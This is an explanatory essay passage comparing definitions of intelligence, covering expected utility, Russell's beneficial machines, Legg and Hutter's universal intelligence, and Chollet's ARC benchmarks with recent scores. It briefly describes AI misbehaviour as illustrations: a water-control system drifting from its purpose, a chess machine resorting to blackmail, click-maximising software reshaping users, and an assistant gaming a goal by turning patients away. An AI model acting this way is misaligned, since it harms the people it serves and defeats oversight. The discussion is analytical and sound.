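Burnell and colleagues avoid most of the weighting problem by reporting a profile of ten faculties, each as a percentile of the human sample. A system above the human median on all ten would have a strong claim to broad ability, and no one would have to decide how to weight attention against memory. But the profile describes only what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues treat its tendencies, including risk-taking and alignment with human values, as a separate subject for evaluation. The water company's system could be above the median on every faculty in the week it began to neglect the water. Someone who holds the value-sustaining definition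 would say that the ten faculties leave out part of intelligence.

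## What does it mean to define intelligence as effective action?

If intelligence is defined as effective action, faculties such as memory and attention matter only for what they contribute to successful action. Russell and Norvig want machines that act "effectively and safely" in novel situations, according to Alex's Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*, which quotes the fourth edition of their textbook. This is an engineering goal, and someone who shares it could still consider a machine that acts unsafely intelligent.

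Effectiveness already covers some kinds of safety, because a delivery robot that falls into a canal fails to make its delivery. The word "safely" adds something only when the robot's performance measure omits a harm that people care about, as when it counts arriving on time but not the danger of cutting through a crowded playground. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, from a rival textbook at artint.info, is more explicit. It lists taking account of an action's effects on society and the environment as one aspect of acting intelligently. But an agent can take account of an effect without avoiding it, as a poisoner does with the effect on the victim.

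### The rational agent

Russell and Norvig sort approaches to AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human performance or an ideal of rationality. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation, concerns human-like behaviour. They prefer rational behaviour, partly because it is more general than correct reasoning, which is only one way to arrive at a good action. They also think rationality, unlike resemblance to a human, has a precise mathematical standard that a designer can use to derive a design.

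Their rational agent picks the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge it has built in. If a utility function represents the performance measure, the agent compares actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

Here P(s | a, e) is the probability of outcome s given action a and the agent's evidence e, and U(s) is the outcome's utility. For each action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

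Suppose the water company's system has to decide whether to tell a district to boil its tap water. A notice causes disruption, with a utility of −10 whether or not the water is contaminated. Sending no notice has a utility of 0 if the water is clean and −1,000 if it is contaminated. On an ordinary day, the chance of contamination is 1 in 1,000:

EU(no notice) = 0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.999 × 0 = −1

EU(notice) = −10

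The system should stay quiet. Then a sensor raises an alarm, and the chance of contamination rises to 5%:

EU(no notice) = 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 0 = −50

EU(notice) = −10

The system should now send the notice. Only the evidence has changed, and sending it is rational even if the water turns out to be clean.

This way of thinking is much older than computers. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Antoine Arnauld added probabilities in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli measured outcomes by utility instead of money in the eighteenth. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Someone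 who instead preferred C to A might pay a small fee for each of three swaps, C for B, B for A and A for C, and end up with the original item and less money.

The word "expected" separates intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" For the first twelve notes, "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. An intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by the thirteenth, but this time the stranger shoots any player who says it. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but "Yes" was still the more intelligent choice.

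In the philosophy thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan objects that good performance often happens without intelligence. For example, a homeowner with no foresight can make a lot of money because local house prices rise. Defining intelligence by expected success excludes the homeowner, who was merely lucky. Guan's example of a student who solves a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure is harder, because the procedure works reliably. The best reply is to change the problem so that the procedure no longer applies, since only a student who understands the mathematics can then adapt. The definition therefore has to include "novel situations".

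### Russell's bacterium

Russell gives a less technical version in *Human Compatible* (2019). He considers something intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. He also says that we can't learn what intelligence is from IQ tests.

Russell's simplest example is *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. It swims in a straight line when its hairlike flagella rotate one way and tumbles on the spot when they rotate the other way. If it alternated between the two regardless of its surroundings, Russell wouldn't call it particularly intelligent. But it swims for longer when it senses that glucose is increasing and tumbles more when glucose is decreasing, so it tends to end up where there is food. Russell considers the objection that evolution built this behaviour into the bacterium's genes, and replies that evolution also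 built the basic design of the human brain. In both cases, evolution produced a mechanism for responding to unpredictable circumstances.

The bacterium fails badly in an environment designed to fool it. If every glucose trail leads to phenol, which is poisonous to it, the bacterium will keep following the trails because it can't learn. Its actions are effective only in surroundings like those it evolved in.

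A definition that gives a bacterium some intelligence departs from ordinary use, and some readers will think it is too broad. But the departure is mild if intelligence comes in degrees. Similarly, ice has a temperature, though nobody would call it warm. A definition that ranked the bacterium above a dog would be a much bigger problem.

### The best program for a limited machine

No real agent can always pick the action with the highest expected utility. Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that computers can't do this even in chess, where the rules are known and every piece is in view. An agent in the real world has less information, far more options and less time. He concludes that if the goal of AI were to build perfect utility maximisers, the field would never make progress.

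His alternative, bounded optimality, starts from the machine. A computer with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of different programs. For a given set of environments, at least one of those programs will do as well as or better than all the others:

bounded-optimal program = the program, among all those the machine can run, with the highest expected utility in those environments

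Suppose a water main bursts and the street will flood unless the control system acts within a minute. One program compares every possible combination of valve settings and finds the best after an hour. Another checks the fifty most promising combinations in ten seconds and usually finds one nearly as good. The second program is better on the system's current computer. On a computer a thousand times faster, the first would finish in under four seconds and might be the better choice.

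Bounded optimality also changes what counts as rational. Russell thinks it makes sense to ask which program will do best on average, but not which action is rational for an agent that can't calculate the answer. A good program has to select which computations are worth doing, much as human chess players consider a few dozen lines of play and ignore the rest. Russell notes that some researchers now explain apparent human irrationality as the result of a good program running on limited hardware. He adds that this explanation depends on making enough assumptions. That qualification is important because a researcher free to choose any assumptions about the hardware and the environments could make almost any mistake look optimal.

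Bounded optimality has an advantage as a target for designers, because a solution always exists, but it works less well as a measure of intelligence. A thermostat may be running the best possible program for a thermostat, while a powerful computer running a mediocre program outperforms it at everything. Bounded optimality measures how well each machine uses what it has, but doesn't rank the two.

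### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Russell now argues against building machines to this definition, at least under what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In an example from the textbook, included in Alex's Notes, a chess machine might resort to blackmail if winning were its only objective and it could act outside the board.

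Russell's real-world example is the software that companies design to maximise clicks by choosing which posts social media users see. It can gain clicks by learning what each user likes, but also by changing users so that they become more predictable, and he says people with more extreme political views are more predictable. He also blames this for the resurgence of fascism, which is far more than the example can establish. His narrower argument requires only that a system can do very well by its own objective through an effect that nobody wanted.

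Russell objects that we don't want machines that are intelligent by the action-based definition, but this doesn't imply that the definition is wrong about what intelligence is. In its place, he defines *beneficial* machines as those whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives rather than theirs. Such a machine would be uncertain about what people want, and Russell argues that this uncertainty would lead it to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

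Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that its owner would value a plan at +10 and a 40% chance that the owner would value it at −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it asks and the owner allows the plan only if it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so asking is best. A machine that is certain the plan is worth +10 expects 10 whether it asks or not, and even a slight delay would make asking worse. The machine therefore has a reason to ask only while it is uncertain, and it would lose that reason even if it became confident in the wrong objective.

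### Universal intelligence

Russell's definitions leave open which environments to count and how to combine the results. Legg and Hutter try to settle both with one formula. They first define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The reward gives the agent a goal without using language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick.

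Rewards arrive over time, so a short test can mislead. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 turns the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards, but the discount rate is arbitrary. If each turn's reward counts for 5% less than the previous one's, a reward 100 turns away has less than 1% of its original weight. If a water company scored a system this way, a failure in the second month might barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment's own rewards determine how much the distant future counts.

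Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, with any element of chance following computable probabilities. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, meaning those with lower Kolmogorov complexity, K. The K of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it, and the K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A random string of the same length usually has a very high K, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

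The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum is over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four terms, but its fifth term is 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer 10 to score better on average. The weights depend on an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty, and an extremely complex environment could still be easy if it gave full reward whatever the agent did.

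Suppose there are only two environments, a coin-guessing game with K = 2 and a maze with K = 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. (Real environments would need longer programs.) Agent A scores 0.9 on the coin game and 0.1 in the maze. Agent B scores 0.6 and 1.0.

Υ(A) = 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.1 ≈ 0.228

Υ(B) = 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/32 × 1.0 ≈ 0.181

A comes out ahead despite being nearly helpless in the maze, because the coin game has eight times the weight.

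Some of the rankings that Legg and Hutter derive are surprising. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, usually repeats that action and occasionally tries one at random. A program that also looks two steps ahead does better still, because it can go without a reward now to get a larger one on the next turn. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would rank, but they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

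### Who chooses the reference machine?

The length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it. In theoretical terms, K depends on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. One machine might have a built-in instruction for coin games and need a longer program for mazes, while another might be the other way round. On the second machine, the maze in the example could have K = 2 and the coin game K = 5. The agents behave exactly as before, but the scores are now

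Υ(A) = 1/32 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.053

Υ(B) = 1/32 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 1.0 ≈ 0.269

and B is about five times as intelligent as A.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. That change is negligible for an object whose shortest program is millions of bits long, but K is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a difference of three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on rankings to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple.

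Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. In one of their constructions, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. They choose the weights so that this environment counts for 0.999 of the total. Every agent that happens to pick the right first action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

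A more elaborate version starts from any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow) and gives most of the weight to an environment that sends agents to hell as soon as they depart from that policy. On a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent of Hutter's from which he and Legg derived their measure, gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine, but an AIXI built on a different machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

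The machines in these proofs are contrived, as Leike and Hutter say, and the theorem doesn't imply that two ordinary programming languages would produce absurd rankings. But it is hard to define which machines are natural. One attempt looked for a stable average over machines based on how easily they imitate each other, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate into some standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer. Any class of machines suitable for learning from evidence must not allow arbitrary weights, which rules out some bad choices but doesn't identify a good one.

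GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. Under universal intelligence, by contrast, every ranking depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards following it and punishes departing from it.

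Occam's razor may not be the right basis for weighting environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's effort to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor. Their argument certainly has a gap. Preferring simple hypotheses may be a good way to learn, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic system cares about the illnesses its patients have, however long a program it would take to simulate those illnesses.

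There is also no general method for calculating K, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a practical substitute, a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. This makes the sum easy to compute, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, and similar choices are disputed in AGI scores.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, uses universal intelligence more loosely. It says that its use of the score "is not literal". The score supports the idea of a continuum from human-level AI to systems that outperform large groups of experts at nearly everything, with AIXI as an endpoint that no computer can reach. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, the report suggests including only tasks of present and future human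 interest, though doing this strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees. This seems a sensible use of the formula, which defines precisely what it would mean to perform well across more and more environments, but a buyer can't use it to find out which of two systems is more intelligent.

### Should a definition divide by resources?

An agent may achieve more because it has more to work with. The online book chapter *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* imagines a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The recipient could now achieve far more goals in far more places but would be no more intelligent. The chapter therefore divides an agent's "optimization power", its ability to bring about what it prefers, by the resources it uses:

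intelligence = optimisation power / resources used

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" refers to the range of problems an agent can handle. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. *What is Intelligence?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopts Yudkowsky's definition as a working one and acknowledges that it is imprecise.

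Legg and Hutter regard resource limits as "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. If limits are unavoidable, they already hold back every real agent's performance, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

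Their framework can also account for the ten billion dollars. In their formula, an agent is a rule for choosing actions, and money is part of the environment. A gift of money changes the situation without changing the rule, so the agent's score stays the same. Computing power is different, because a faster processor can change which actions the agent chooses. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that universal intelligence ignores the agent's own computation. The paper instead compares the work needed to reach the same goal from different starting states.

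Dividing optimisation power by resources used can rank agents in ways that conflict with our ordinary idea of intelligence. An agent with one unit of power that uses one unit of resources scores 1, while an agent with 900 units of power that uses 1,000 units of resources scores 0.9. The first is more efficient, but few people would call it more intelligent. A bacterium that runs on almost no energy might score higher than any human. The ranking also depends on whether the resource is energy, time, memory or experience. François Chollet's definition, for example, concerns how efficiently a system turns experience into skill. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same resources, or report performance and resource use separately.

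Including a system's resources in the definition of intelligence helps with one old puzzle. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter's definition would count this machine as intelligent if it performed well in a wide range of environments, however it worked. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) divides by a term for the system's capacity, which distinguishes a look-up table from an algorithm even when their outputs match. This is a reason to include resources if you think the table is obviously unintelligent, but not if you only want to know whether the machine will give good answers.

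### Can anyone tell what an agent wants?

Russell's definition refers to what an entity wants, which nobody can observe directly. Even with *E. coli*, he says only that we can assume it wants more glucose. The problem is worse with more complex agents. A father who loses a chess game to his young daughter acted badly if he was trying to win, but he may be a good player who acted well by losing on purpose to please her.

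Defining intelligence as effective action is empty unless we restrict what an agent might want. For any behaviour, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Every agent, and even a falling stone, therefore perfectly maximises some utility function.

Setting the goal from outside, as Legg and Hutter do with rewards, avoids this, but then a low score could mean either that the father couldn't win or that he didn't try. An observer can instead change the circumstances. If the father starts winning when there is a large prize for it, he probably wasn't doing his best before. Enough of these tests can make one explanation much more likely than another, and people rely on such evidence about each other all the time. The evidence never gives certainty, because two different goals can call for the same actions in every situation so far. In the water system's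 first month, for example, keeping the water safe and keeping the electricity bill low may have called for the same actions.

### Goals that nobody judges

In all these versions, the goal comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter put the reward in the environment so that the agent can't score itself, and they compare an agent that controlled its own reward to a person taking drugs. But the definition doesn't assess whether the goal is worth pursuing, so a skilled poisoner and a skilled doctor can have the same score.

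Defenders of the definition can reply that counting the effective pursuit of bad goals as intelligence is an advantage. If only good goals counted, "intelligent but dangerous" would be a contradiction, and Russell couldn't state his warning about machines that very effectively pursue the wrong objective. People can accept the definition without accepting the orthogonality thesis, which is the separate claim that a highly intelligent agent could have any goal.

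The reply is convincing for moral judgements but less so for the ability to notice that a goal has stopped making sense. Suppose a manager tells two assistants to shorten a clinic's waiting list. One turns patients away, while the other sees that this would defeat the purpose and finds more appointments. Most people would call the second more intelligent, even though both achieved the stated goal. For a related reason, Guan proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt.

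The action-based definition can still give the right answer if the performance measure is the patients' health rather than the length of the list. But then someone other than the agent has to choose that measure, and an agent can score well on a measure without treating it as its own goal, as the water system did for a month.

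## How can effective action in novel situations be tested?

To test how well an agent acts in novel situations, a tester has to know what the agent has already practised and what its designers built in. If the water company had rehearsed burst mains with its system a thousand times before the first real one, the system's quick response would be much less impressive, because an engineer could have got the same result by writing out the valve settings in advance.

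### How designers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that designers can give a system any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned how, and the ability to learn chess is useful for many other things. A chess program may be unable to learn anything, so its play is better evidence of its programmers' intelligence than of its own.

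Chollet thinks no task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. AI researchers have often complained that people stop calling a skill intelligent as soon as a machine has it. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses acquiring a skill with the skill that results.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalisation difficulty.

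The *scope* is the set of tasks used to compare systems, each weighted by how much skill at it matters. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible mind. Chollet rejects this and uses tasks that matter to humans, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people navigate well in two dimensions but very badly in four.

*Priors* are the part of a task's solution that the system already contains when training starts. Irrelevant knowledge barely counts, so adding an encyclopedia of birds to a chess program hardly changes its priors for chess.

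*Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives while learning and did not already have. If a fast learner masters a task in ten lessons and then sits through ninety more, only the first ten count as experience. A slow learner who needs all hundred lessons therefore has more experience.

*Generalisation difficulty* is how far a solution that works in new situations differs from the simplest one that worked in training, after allowing for what the system knew at the start. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The next number, −0.1, is also labelled "true", so the rule fails. A learner that had stored both earlier numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Storing them took more space and had no benefit at the time, but Chollet argues that preparing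 for an uncertain future requires storing information that has no immediate use.

In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose systems A and B both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. Both start with priors of 0.2, but A needs 0.2 units of experience and B needs 0.6.

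A: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.9

B: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.45

System A is twice as intelligent on this task, though both systems would score the same on a test of skill alone. If a designer had built the complete solution into a third system, the task's generalisation difficulty for that system would be zero, and so would the system's intelligence score.

The full formula measures information by the length of the shortest program, as universal intelligence does, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It also may not measure what a buyer wants. The water company would probably choose a system that has everything engineers know about burst mains built in over one that learns faster but starts with nothing. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task won't change. His definition is useful when the company expects problems that neither it nor the designers can list in advance.

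### An ARC puzzle

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a practical test that approximates this definition. It contains 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three examples, each pairing an input grid with the correct output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until the two touch. Suppose the red shape moves three squares right in the first example and five squares down in the second. The rule "move red three squares right" explains only the first example, but "move red towards blue until they touch" explains both. The test-taker must then draw the whole output grid for a new input, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong.

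The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols. They assume only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have from birth or soon after, for example that objects persist, small quantities can be counted and shapes can be symmetrical. This is meant to give people and machines similar prior knowledge. He also kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers couldn't solve them and program in the answers.

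Chollet himself listed several weaknesses, including that nobody had established that ARC scores predicted anything outside the test and that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that every puzzle has a single correct answer, which the test-taker reaches by finding the simplest rule. Many practical problems, such as rerouting water, can have several acceptable solutions, and the simplest solution may be a bad one.

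A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. At least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported when they introduced the test. By December, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, had verified scores of up to 37.6% for commercial models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

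### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes it, says the agent is "never told the objective nor provided instructions". The agent is told which actions are available, but has to try them to learn what they do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs. The number of actions is a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense.

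One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis from September 2026, describes how GPT-6 Astra played it in a setup that let it write and run code. It first wrote a program to find a route through the maze. When it met guards, it added rules for combat, and later it wrote a program to model the patrols' movements. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

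Frontier models scored under 1% at the launch. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on the software connecting the model to the game.

On ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories instead of losing them. OpenAI had pressed for this change in July. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6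 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies' models, but since September it has reported both results.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
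| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December 6. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79%. ARC Prize doesn't name the setup behind the 97.7% in its list of results, but that score is so far above the model's standard score that it almost certainly comes from an adapter run.

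ARC Prize's September results cover GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, which let the model remember its earlier work, scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. On the standard setup they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Working out the games' rules can't have been the main difficulty, since the model did this almost perfectly with the adapter. The standard score seems to depend largely on how well a model writes notes for itself. That ability is useful, but it isn't what most people think of when they hear that a model scored 70% on a test of adapting to new situations.

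### Are the models now better than people?

The claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person beats them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers revised or dropped games that were too hard for people. Each participant had one attempt at a game and the same information as the models.

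For a stricter comparison, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. This median leaves out everyone who gave up on the level, so it probably overstates how efficient people are. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than models even after models could finish the games, and says it was wrong.

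This doesn't establish that the model is more intelligent by Chollet's formula, because actions in the game measure only experience. The denominator also includes priors, and nobody knows how much of what a language model learned from its training data helps with these games. A person who had spent years playing thousands of puzzle games would also need fewer moves. The formula leaves out energy, which Chollet mentions as another way to measure efficiency. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

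### What does a nearly solved test show?

A near-perfect score could mean that models have acquired the ability or that the test was too narrow to measure it. The evidence partly supports both explanations.

There is strong evidence that the models have a real ability. The games were unpublished, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Even without an adapter, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% between May and September. ARC Prize's organisers also point to results outside the test, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. According to Faisal, they say such work draws on the same abilities as the games, including planning, memory and exploration.

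Chollet said in 2019 that ARC lacked this kind of outside evidence, but the evidence doesn't closely match the scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. A low score on the standard setup was therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't solve new problems.

There is also good evidence that the tests are narrow. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), built from scratch for the test, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The model is tiny by current standards, and nobody would expect it to reroute a water supply. It still scored about as high as the best commercial model verified a year earlier, although the leaderboards used different puzzles.

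Developers can also prepare for a test's format without seeing its questions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The system does no training on the test games, so its agents do learn during a game. But Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices made for these competitions, so by Chollet's argument some of the credit belongs to the developer.

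Chollet never treated ARC as a conclusive test. In 2019 he compared his hopes for it with earlier hopes that progress in chess would lead to general ability, and in 2024 he wrote that it was "not an acid test for AGI". In its September analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

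Critics could reasonably call this moving the goalposts, and ARC Prize partly agrees. Its stated aim is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it needs a new test whenever models close the old gap. This is a sensible way to direct research but a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because a low score on the newest version reflects both the system's general ability and the designers' success in finding something difficult.

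### Mitchell's criticism

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition (*Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, interview in Quanta Magazine, August 2026). She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She wants to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, who, like AI, can't explain how they reached an answer.

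One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions of the test and found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was responding to slight movements that people made without realising.

A tester could run similar checks with ARC by recolouring a puzzle or changing a game's rules halfway through, then seeing whether the model still performs as well. The comparison of the two setups was a check of this kind, and it showed how much the scores depended on memory.

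GPT-6 Astra's notes from the games provide some evidence that it isn't relying on a trick like the horse's. They record objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation that the model made up as it played. But the adapter runs, which produced the best scores, also rely on stored reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. Mitchell's criticism applies most strongly to those runs, because the testers can see only part of how the model succeeds.

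### What the games leave out

In ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to discover the goal, but it doesn't have to choose or judge it, as with the other action-based measures. Chollet's definition assumes that a system aims to become skilled at its task, and he says he doesn't try to model why it would.

The tests are also short. Human participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, and Frieder's system had nine hours for its whole run. In Chollet's basic formula, the system starts afresh with each new task, though he says the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime. Such short tests would not reveal that a system drifts from its purpose after a month. Researchers who study goal drift have to run agents for longer or give them reasons to abandon their original goal.

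Mistakes in these games also do little harm. A wasted move lowers the score slightly, but opening the wrong valve in a water system to see what happens could make people ill. Chollet suggests that a definition could also reward learning without taking dangerous risks, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions.

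## What would it mean to define intelligence as sustaining values?

Several existing definitions of intelligence are related to "value-sustaining intelligence", though no philosopher or AI researcher seems to have proposed one under that name. In an early definition, which Legg and Hutter include in their collection, the psychologist George Stoddard listed seven features of intelligent activity, among them difficulty, abstractness and "social value". He added that an intelligent person can maintain such activity while resisting emotional forces. More recently, the Hartman Institute's *Axiological Intelligence* has used that term for the ability to work out what is worth doing with what one knows. A definition by the futurist Richard Yonck, which Conversational Leadership quotes, includes a system's ability to "perpetuate itself".

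In a podcast debate with Russell on whether AI threatens human existence, Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones. An online commentary, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, concludes that they were using "intelligence" in two senses. Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. The commentary adds that ordinary English gives Mitchell's sense some support, since people might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent for pursuing one short-sighted goal very effectively.

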